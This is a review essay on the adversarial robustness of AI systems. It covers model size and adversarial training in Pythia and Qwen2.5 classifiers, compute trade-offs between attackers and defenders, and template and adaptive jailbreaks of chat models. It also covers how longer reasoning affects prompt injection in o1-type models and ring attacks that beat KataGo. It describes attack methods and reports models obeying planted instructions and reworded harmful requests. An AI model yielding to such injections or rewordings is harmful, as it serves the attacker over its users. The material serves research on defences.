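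Most of the experiment used Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. The team turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that generates text with one that outputs a label. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The team also tested Qwen2.5, a newer and much more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

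Every Pythia model was trained on the same text, so the comparison varies the number of parameters and holds data fixed. According to the law of robustness, this is the kind of scaling most likely to help. With data fixed, however, the experiment can't measure the effect of more pretraining data. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens, but it differs from Pythia in too many other ways for a comparison between the families to isolate the effect of data.

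Each classifier made three passes through 20,000 ordinary examples of its task. There were six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- checking whether two passwords match
- picking the longer of two words
- picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations
- picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations

A seventh task involved generating text. Chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests, and another language model judged whether they had answered.

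All three attacks append a short string of tokens to the input. One tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. Another uses the model's gradient to find promising token replacements and keeps the most damaging one. The third builds the string piece by piece, using only the model's outputs. The results below are for the gradient attack unless stated otherwise.

This set-up avoids two problems that complicate the work on images. A spam email is still spam after ten odd tokens are added to the end, so the attacks should rarely produce invalid examples, and the team checked a sample by hand. The small models are also nearly as good as the large ones at the easy tasks, so differences in attack success rate mostly reflect robustness rather than general ability. The smallest Pythia classifier labels at least 98.0% of ordinary emails correctly, and the largest at least 99.0%.

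### Size without adversarial training

Scale improved robustness on film reviews, where the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the word-length task, size made no difference. On spam, the success rate rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a more than fiftyfold increase in size. Gleave's figures for spam, a fall from about 90% to 10%, compare only the smallest and largest models, so they don't show this rise.

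Qwen2.5 was no more consistent. Larger models resisted better on film reviews and on the harmlessness comparison, but not on spam.

Some of this inconsistency is due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from several points in the last 3% of pretraining. These versions should be almost interchangeable, but their robustness varied widely. The variation could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. The researchers explain that training can end at many solutions that do equally well on ordinary text, and that standard training does not favour the ones that happen to be robust. Each Pythia size also came from a single pretraining run, so only trends across the whole family deserve much weight, not differences between neighbouring sizes.

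The harmful-request task was the exception, because every increase in size made the Qwen2.5 chat models harder to attack. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already been trained by their developer to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues believe this safety training explains the clean trend, because larger models learn more from each safety example. That fits their results on adversarial training, but they had no chat models without safety training to compare. The smallest model also behaved safely on only 55.6% of the requests before any attack, compared with 98.1% for the largest, so its refusals were probably weak to begin with and easy to overturn.

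An older study points the same way. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had people try to provoke harmful answers from models of three sizes. Howe and colleagues describe the overall link between size and resistance as weak, and note that three sizes are too few to show a clear trend. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, became harder to break between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, while the others showed no trend. Size therefore seems to have helped only when developers had trained the models to resist.

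More recent evidence comes from reward models, which guide a chatbot's training by scoring its answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three of them, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All had learned from 26 million human or automated preference judgements, and as far as is publicly known, none had undergone adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. An attack that inserts sentences into the text succeeded more often on larger models.

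### What attackers get for more computation

While the effect of the defender's model size is erratic, the effect of the attacker's budget is smooth. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate ρ follows roughly this line as the attacker spends more computation κ:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope a measures how much the attacker gains from using more computation, since doubling it multiplies the odds by 2 to the power a.

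A larger model could be safer by having a lower slope, so that extra attack computation raises the attacker's success rate by less. On film reviews, the slope fell by about 0.42 with each tenfold increase in parameters. Suppose a small model has a slope of 2.4 and attacks on it succeed 10% of the time. Doubling the attack computation multiplies the odds of success by 5.3, which raises the success rate to about 37%. For a model 1,000 times larger, the slope would be about 1.14, and the same doubling would raise the success rate from 10% to only 20%.

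The helpfulness task followed a similar pattern, with the slope falling by 0.33 for each tenfold increase in model size. The slope also fell on the harmlessness task, by 0.24, but individual models were scattered widely around that trend. On the spam task it fell by only 0.08, with so much scatter that the trend may not be real. It hardly changed on the password task and rose slightly on the word-length task. Increasing model size therefore clearly reduced the return on extra attack computation in two of the six tasks, film reviews (the best case) and helpfulness.

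### Size with adversarial training

Adversarial training had a much larger and more reliable effect. The team ran the loop described earlier, with 200 new attacked examples a round, and strengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on. Without this increase, the search would have stopped finding failures. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of a stronger, 128-step attack from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved, whereas image models persistently lost accuracy.

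Large models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but their lead didn't grow. Howe and colleagues had reported in 2024 that small models levelled off at lower robustness than large ones, but warned that the small models might need more rounds of adversarial training. In the later experiments, the smallest model got 60 rounds and the largest got 5, and the small models no longer appeared to level off.

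Larger models need fewer attacked examples to become robust but more computation, so whether they are easier to make robust depends on which of the two is scarcer. Canale estimated both effects by applying a preregistered method to the published data for the eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% that held at the next measurement, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On spam, the number of training examples needed to reach the target scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.42, and the computation scaled as the same number to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 60% fewer examples and four times as much computation.

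A large model learns more from each example but takes more computation to train, so it suits a developer who pays people to write attacks and is limited by the number of examples, while a small model suits one who generates attacks automatically and is limited by computation. Either way, adversarial training takes little computation compared with pretraining. On the spam task, reaching the target took about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. At these sizes, saving that computation is a poor reason to hope that scale will replace adversarial training.

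### Attacks that were not in training

Developers can't train on every future attack, so robustness that transfers to new attacks matters more than robustness to the training attack. Howe and colleagues' results on transfer are mixed.

Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size against the weaker attack that builds its string piece by piece, with no special advantage for larger models. Training against random strings helped much less. It lowered the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained little. The team suspects that models trained on random strings learn only a crude rule, such as treating gibberish at the end of the input as suspect, which helps a very fragile model but not a less fragile one.

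The 2024 report by Howe and colleagues found the reverse, with only the larger models benefiting. The results may differ because that report tested with a 10-step gradient attack and the later paper used 128 steps. Canale's reanalysis supports the later paper's conclusion that this kind of training isn't enough. After training on random strings, no Pythia model of any size reduced the gradient attack's success rate below 10% on any of four tasks, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

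Larger models were better at resisting attacks that placed their string in a new position. The attacks used in training all put the string at the end of the text. When it was inserted 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Harder tasks required larger models. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters resisted the moved string on the spam task but not on the harmlessness comparison.

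When the string came at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. The team ran this test only once per model because it was expensive, but the result was consistent across sizes. Larger models generalise somewhat further beyond the attacks they trained on, but they eventually fail too. This gives some support to the claim that scale makes adversarial training work better, but none to the idea that a developer could stop looking for new kinds of attack.

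### Who gains when both sides spend more

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training along the bottom and the computation needed to attack a single input with a 2% chance of success up the side. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size gets its own line. If a line has slope s, then

$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}$$

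A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. All the measured slopes were below 1, so the attacker can maintain its success rate with a smaller proportional increase than the defender's. If the slope is 0.5, for example, and the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much as before. To make attacks require ten times as much computation, the defender would have to use 100 times as much. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

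This describes a developer who keeps training the same model. The team also noticed that the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, meaning that attacks took more compute for a given amount of defence. They suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Canale's exponents allow a test of this, although Canale measured only the defender's compute. Every model faced the same 128-step attack, and each step runs the model, so the attacker's compute is proportional to the number of parameters. Attacking a model ten times larger therefore takes ten times as much compute. The table shows how much more compute the defender needs to hold the attack's success rate at 10%.

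| Task | Exponent for defence computation | 95% interval | Increase in defence cost for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Longer word | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

In all four tasks, the defender's compute grows more slowly than the attacker's. For spam, the slope of attacker compute against defender compute is 1/0.60, or about 1.7, when moving from one model size to the next, but below 1 when staying with a single model. The claimed direction of the trend therefore holds, at least for these models and this attack.

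The advantage, though, probably requires a much larger model than developers are likely to build soon. The 128-step attack uses a few millionths of the model's pretraining computation. If it uses three millionths, then the developer of the 2.6-billion-parameter spam classifier, who used 0.03%, needed about 100 times as much computation as someone attacking one email. That ratio is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.40, so reducing it from 100 to 1 would take a model 100,000 times larger, with about 260 trillion parameters. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

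Equal compute for attacker and defender may also be the wrong threshold. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every input. A spammer who has to optimise a new string for each of a million emails is therefore already at a disadvantage, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer from a chatbot is not.

The exponents may be too favourable to the defender. Canale points out that the small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated their compute figures and made those of large models seem to rise less steeply. Among the four smallest sizes, which all trained in the same way, the exponent for spam could be anything from −0.37 to 0.87. The exponent may also increase with size, though the evidence falls just short of statistical significance. If it passed 1, the trend would favour the attacker.

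A more basic problem is that the attacker needs ten times as much compute only because the model is ten times larger. The attack takes no more steps than before. An attacker who can find a working string without running the large model avoids the extra compute.

### Cheap attacks on chat models

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much this matters. They attacked Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes with 200 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to ten attempts got a harmful answer. They used both the gradient attack and a low-compute attack that puts the request into a ready-made jailbreak template, such as one that asks the model to play a role. The table gives compute in trillions of operations.

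| Parameters | Gradient attack: success rate | Gradient attack: cost of reaching 50% success | Template attack: success rate | Template attack: cost of reaching 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. Nearly all of the increase comes from running a bigger model, since the largest is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the attacker needed only about a third more steps. Howe and colleagues had also found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to break.

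Model size made little difference to the template attack. Its success rate fell only from 99% to 94% with the larger models, so a sensible attacker would use it. The compute it required rose 2.8-fold, but this figure is harder to interpret than the success rate because it includes a judge model that reads every answer and stays the same size throughout.

How developers trained a model mattered much more than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. The template attack always worked on the version that had only been pretrained. Its success rate fell to 50% after the model learned to imitate good example answers, then rose to 67% and 90% after two later stages of training.

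Training a model against some attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. One version of Qwen3-4B had extra reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in natural language. An attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request worked 98% of the time on the original model and 75% on this version, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. This is only one pair of models, but the result matches the trade-off that Alex Ray conjectured. Developers can detect such a trade-off only by testing with attacks that were not used in training.

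The study compares model sizes only up to 7 billion parameters. It also allows only ten attempts and includes no attacks designed against a particular defence, so the true success rates are probably higher. The attackers' shortcut of optimising strings on a small model was only partly successful. Those strings worked on Qwen3-8B 15% of the time, and further optimisation on the small model didn't help beyond a certain point.

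### How far classifiers can stand in for agents

Using classifiers made the main experiment possible because each input has one correct label, so it is clear whether an attack worked, and because even a model with 7.6 million parameters can detect spam. On the harmful-request task, only the Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters behaved safely more than 90% of the time before any attack, which leaves a very narrow range of sizes to study. Companies also use classifiers to filter chatbot inputs and outputs, so their robustness matters in its own right.

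An agent that reads email, searches the web and runs code gives an attacker far more opportunities than a spam filter, because it can fail at any step and in many ways, while the filter can make only one mistake per email. The attacks in these experiments also add meaningless tokens, whereas a jailbreak that uses argument, flattery or role-play relies on the model understanding it, and larger models understand more. Canale's survey of earlier work includes one such attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Larger models needed fewer examples before they behaved badly too. In the spam task, a more capable model gives the attacker nothing extra to exploit. The classifiers also answer immediately, so the results don't show whether letting a model reason for longer would help defend it.

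Agents are therefore likely to do worse than the curves for adversarially trained classifiers suggest. The failure against strings at the start of the text probably carries over to agents, because an attacker can plant an instruction anywhere in a web page or an email. An agent that has learned to ignore suspicious text in one position will meet it in another.

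## Spending more computation when the model answers

Howe and colleagues' classifiers answer immediately, but many language models now write out a chain of reasoning first, and a developer can let them write more of it. The computation a model uses this way, after training, is called inference-time computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of OpenAI's early reasoning models became harder to attack as they reasoned for longer, although the team did no adversarial training for the tasks it tested. This is the strongest experimental case that some kind of scale can produce robustness by itself. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's three lead authors, had said in 2022 that the problem would not go away with scale. He and his coauthors still hold this view about scaling up training, but argue that scaling up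 computation at answering time is different.

### Longer reasoning against stronger attacks

The models were o1-preview and o1-mini. In the simplest experiments, the prompt contained a maths problem, a block of text between two tags, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker could write anything in the block except the closing tag, and won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. These goals are artificial, but they make it obvious whether an attack has worked.

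The researchers varied the attacker's effort and the model's reasoning separately. They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and used three main attacks:

- A many-shot attack fills the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, and gets stronger as it gets longer.
- An automated attacker, itself a language model, sees how its earlier attempts failed and tries again, up to 25 times.
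- A soft-token attack replaces words with lists of numbers optimised by gradient descent, which requires access to the model's internals.

The success rate of a many-shot attack of any given length fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, apparently because a model that barely reasons can't follow the attacker's instructions either. Longer reasoning also helped against the automated attacker on these maths tasks, and against soft tokens in nearly every case. But when there was no limit on the size of the numbers in the soft tokens, adding more tokens soon brought the attacker's success rate close to 100%.

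A more realistic test gave the model a question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the three levels in between. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the success rate was still well above zero.

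Zaremba and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning lets a model check an instruction against its rules. In one transcript, a block of text that the model was told to ignore held 22 examples, all with the answer 42. The model's reasoning includes 42 as a possible answer, followed by a statement that the examples are inside the block and then the calculation 66 × 53 = 3,498.

For longer reasoning to stop an attack, the model has to tell instructions apart from data, rules covering the case have to exist, and the model has to know them. It must then apply them to an input unlike anything in its training. The paper claims that longer reasoning helps only with this last step. A model with the wrong rules could reason at length and still do what the attacker wants.

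### Requests that the rules don't settle

Longer reasoning did little to stop the automated attacker when it could reword a harmful request freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of bad intent. The many-shot attack's success rate also stayed below 5% on ordinary harmful requests, but rose to as much as 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense. One model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but described common methods when asked how people had done it in previous years.

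Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. OpenAI's policies may allow an answer to the reworded question, so the grader may have counted a permitted answer as a successful attack. That's plausible for plagiarism. But chatbots have to apply vague rules all the time, and attackers will look for them. Attack success rates approach zero mostly on tasks where the right behaviour is clear.

The team also found that attackers can target the reasoning itself. A "think less" prompt made o1-mini reason more briefly, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case, except at the lowest reasoning setting. In some of these cases, the model seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. More reasoning helps on average, but a developer can't assume that a particular answer is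 safer because it took longer.

### Had the models already trained against attacks?

The statement that there was no adversarial training applies only to the tasks in the paper. For harmful requests, the experiments relied on policies that the models had learned in safety training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI had earlier trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore prompt injections written by other language models. Zaremba and colleagues say that developers train their models against known attacks, in a game of "whack-a-mole". The o1 models' training therefore probably included some attacks, though not necessarily the ones in these tests.

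The same model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer. Earlier training can't explain that difference, so the benefit of reasoning is real, but it may depend on that training. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. They started from a puzzling result in OpenAI's paper. When a version of o1 that can process images reasoned for longer, the success rate of attacks on its images fell only from 46% to 39% and then levelled off.

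They compared three related models, one with no adversarial training, one with a little, and one with a lot. An attacker with full access adjusted the pixels of a photograph to make the model give a wrong answer, for example that a football is a cube. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to trust a written description over the image, with the description repeated up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed, so higher numbers mean more robustness.

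| Adversarial training | Limit 16/255, no rule | Limit 16/255, description repeated five times | Limit 64/255, no rule | Limit 64/255, description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | no success in 100 steps | no success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text gave the model with the most adversarial training about 38 more steps at the larger limit, and the model with none about one. But the models were only reading a repeated description, not reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues had them reason step by step about 200 attacked images, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model with no adversarial training and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the model with the most. The difference between those gains could easily be due to chance. A separate model trained to reason at length gives better evidence. Thousands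 of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

Even a model with 90 billion parameters gained little from reasoning. On the same attacked images, but with a harder list of possible answers, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

These results suggest that, for images, inference-time computation works better when combined with adversarial training and can't replace it. They may not carry over fully to text. An attacked image can corrupt the model's representation of the image before any reasoning starts, whereas a model can still read an instruction planted in an email and reason about whether to follow it.

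### When longer reasoning hurts

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the budget, they cut off its reasoning and asked for the final answer, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it going.

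The tests reproduced part of OpenAI's result. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. The share of cases in which it kept a secret key hidden also rose, from around 60% to 80%. The models had a clear rule to apply, because the prompts explicitly told them not to follow instructions in the data. On harmful requests, extra reasoning again made little difference.

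All this assumes that the attacker sees only the final answer. If the reasoning is visible too, longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of containing forbidden material, regardless of the tokens before it, the chance that the reasoning contains some is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. They acknowledge that this matters little for prompt injection, where the attacker usually cares about what the model does in the end. It matters much more for secret keys and dangerous instructions, which are as useful to an attacker in the reasoning as in the answer.

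Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools in the middle of their reasoning, and planted instructions to make unsafe calls. One model resisted every time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The tools were simulated and the attacks were simple, so the results suggest a risk for agents more than they measure its size.

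Better reasoning can also make a model better at carrying out the attacker's plan. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared the agent model Qwen-Flash with its reasoning on and off. In a simulated banking task, one kind of planted instruction worked 33% of the time without reasoning and 66% with it. Attacks also succeeded more often with reasoning on in most of the other combinations of task and attack.

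*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, and with 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. The request for long reasoning may itself have made the model more compliant, so the length of the reasoning isn't necessarily the cause.

A model can detect an attack and still comply with it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined agents that had just read a planted instruction, and estimated how much of the variation in what they did next was already determined at that point. Turning reasoning on lowered this share by 24 percentage points, which means that part of the decision was now made during the reasoning. The reasoning discussed the planted instruction early on in most of the runs where the agent obeyed it, and in nearly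 half of those where it resisted. Longer reasoning therefore gives a model more opportunity both to check its rules and to find reasons not to follow them.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues provide a standard for judging how strong the attacks in these studies were. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks all follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The team used four versions of it:

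- following the model's gradient
- training an attacking model by reinforcement learning
- having a language model rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries
- running a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Three of the defences relied on training the model on attacks prepared in advance. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate on a standard set of planted instructions was 2%, and the rewriting attack raised it to 96%. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed every time. A detector called PIGuard did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

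The same attack also worked on models with no added defence, including two that can reason before they answer. It succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, which had resisted the standard attack completely. Its successes against GPT-5 Mini typically took 58 queries. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker stopped after 25, so it would have missed at least half of them. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that some of the near-zero success rates in OpenAI's paper would rise with a more persistent attacker.

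The contest also tested undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning. With up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the model was easier to attack in three of five scenarios and harder in two. The share of successful submissions rose from 2.9% to 12.8% in a travel task but fell from 28.8% to 10.7% in a task set in a workplace chat program. The contest rules may have raised the success rate against the reasoning version, because an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, and a more capable agent does that more often. The comparison is also limited because participants varied in skill and each scenario was a single task.

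Other tests found that more reasoning had little effect on robustness. In a separate public contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and that longer reasoning had almost no effect on o3-mini. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its two strongest jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level.

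### Reasoning and scale in training

Zaremba and colleagues compared the same trained models at different reasoning settings, so their results can't show what more parameters or data would do. They believe that scaling up pretraining has brought little or no robustness, and they cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models with more pretraining computation did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

Training at a larger scale could still help indirectly, since models learn to reason during training and a more capable one may make better use of the same number of tokens. But larger models may also rely too heavily on their own reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models were less robust when researchers inserted short irrelevant thoughts into their reasoning.

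Extra reasoning also adds computation to every answer, including the vast majority that nobody is attacking, whereas a round of adversarial training is done once. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the longest reasoning for high-stakes decisions, which works if the system can recognise them. Attackers can also use more reasoning to plan their attacks.

OpenAI has not treated reasoning as a replacement for training. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) introduced a dataset for training models to put trusted instructions first and resist prompt injection.

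To test whether reasoning could replace adversarial training for text, researchers would need a model that had learned to reason from mathematics and code alone, with no safety training or examples of attacks. They could give it clear rules in the prompt and compare it with an adversarially trained copy, optimising new attacks for each model at each reasoning length. If successful attacks became equally rare on both models as reasoning got longer, adversarial training would be unnecessary, at least where the rules are clear. If only the adversarially trained copy became more resistant, McDonald and colleagues' finding about images would also hold for text.

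## Superhuman Go programs

Failures under attack are easier to interpret in Go than in image classification or chatbots. When a classifier or chatbot fails, the model may not be good enough at its task yet, or the attack may not really have worked, as when an altered picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse. Both explanations are less likely in Go, because programs have played it better than any human for years and the rules decide who won. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that Go should favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well, since the aim of both is to win.

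Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Learning from games against itself

Most research on attacks in Go targets KataGo, a very strong open-source program created by David Wu. Its neural network looks at a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. A search then uses these estimates to look ahead. The length of the search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the moves under consideration. KataGo learns by self-play:

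1. The current network plays games against itself, using search to choose its moves.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network plays the next games.

Self-play looks a lot like adversarial training. The opponent is trying to win and gets stronger whenever the program does, so any weakness that is easy to find should make the program lose games until training removes it. There is also some theoretical support, since certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to choose each option with probability one third.

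In the classic idealised version, however, each player finds the best possible reply to everything the other has done so far. KataGo plays a copy of itself, which has the same blind spots. Suppose the network wrongly believes that a certain kind of group is safe. Its opponent believes this too and doesn't attack the group, so the game ends without exposing the mistake. (OpenAI's GPT-Red avoids this problem because Wallace and colleagues train the attacker as a separate model with its own goal.)

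Self-play therefore has the same gap as other standard training, in this case for positions the program seldom reaches when playing itself. If a weakness decides one game in ten million, the 95 million training games in KataGo's current run would contain only about ten examples of it.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a KataGo network and trained a second network purely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradients. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of using the attacker's own network for both players. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so the team started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

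The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass fixed this completely. The team then used about 14% of KataGo's training computation to train a new attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness. The table shows the new attacker's results against the unpatched KataGo.

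| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost most games to the attacker. More search helps, as longer reasoning helped some language models, but the search relies on the same faulty network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

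The weakness involves groups that form a ring. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. An amateur would capture the small group inside the ring first.

Wu reported in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo often evaluates such a position correctly once someone edits it to break the ring. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he suggested that the network has learned to count liberties by passing information from stone to stone, a method that works in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, the count could go all the way around and include the same liberties twice. He thought self-play produces too few rings to force the network to learn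 a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two extra stones and more time in an official match against KataGo in July 2026. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026).

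The trained attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a very weak Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly. KataGo would easily beat Wang. The attacker's weakness matters because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not count as an attack.

Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have used ring attacks to beat several more. KataGo also didn't steadily lose its weaknesses as it improved. An attack that worked against an early version mostly failed against later ones, but the attack on the latest version also did badly against the early one. Wang and colleagues infer that different versions have different weaknesses.

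### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. This small share was enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

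KataGo's developers kept adding positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions. They also tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker to beat the result. The second was a new program with a different architecture. KataGo's convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods of the board, so the team trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

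The last column of the results table compares the attacker's training computation, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, with that of the program it faced.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New, without rings | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New, with rings | 65% | 13% |
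| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | New, with rings | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | New, with rings | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | New, with rings | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Trained separately | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Trained separately | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth-round attacker | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth-round attacker | 42% | 26% |
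| Vision transformer | 512 | Original | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Original, trained further | 78% | 467% |

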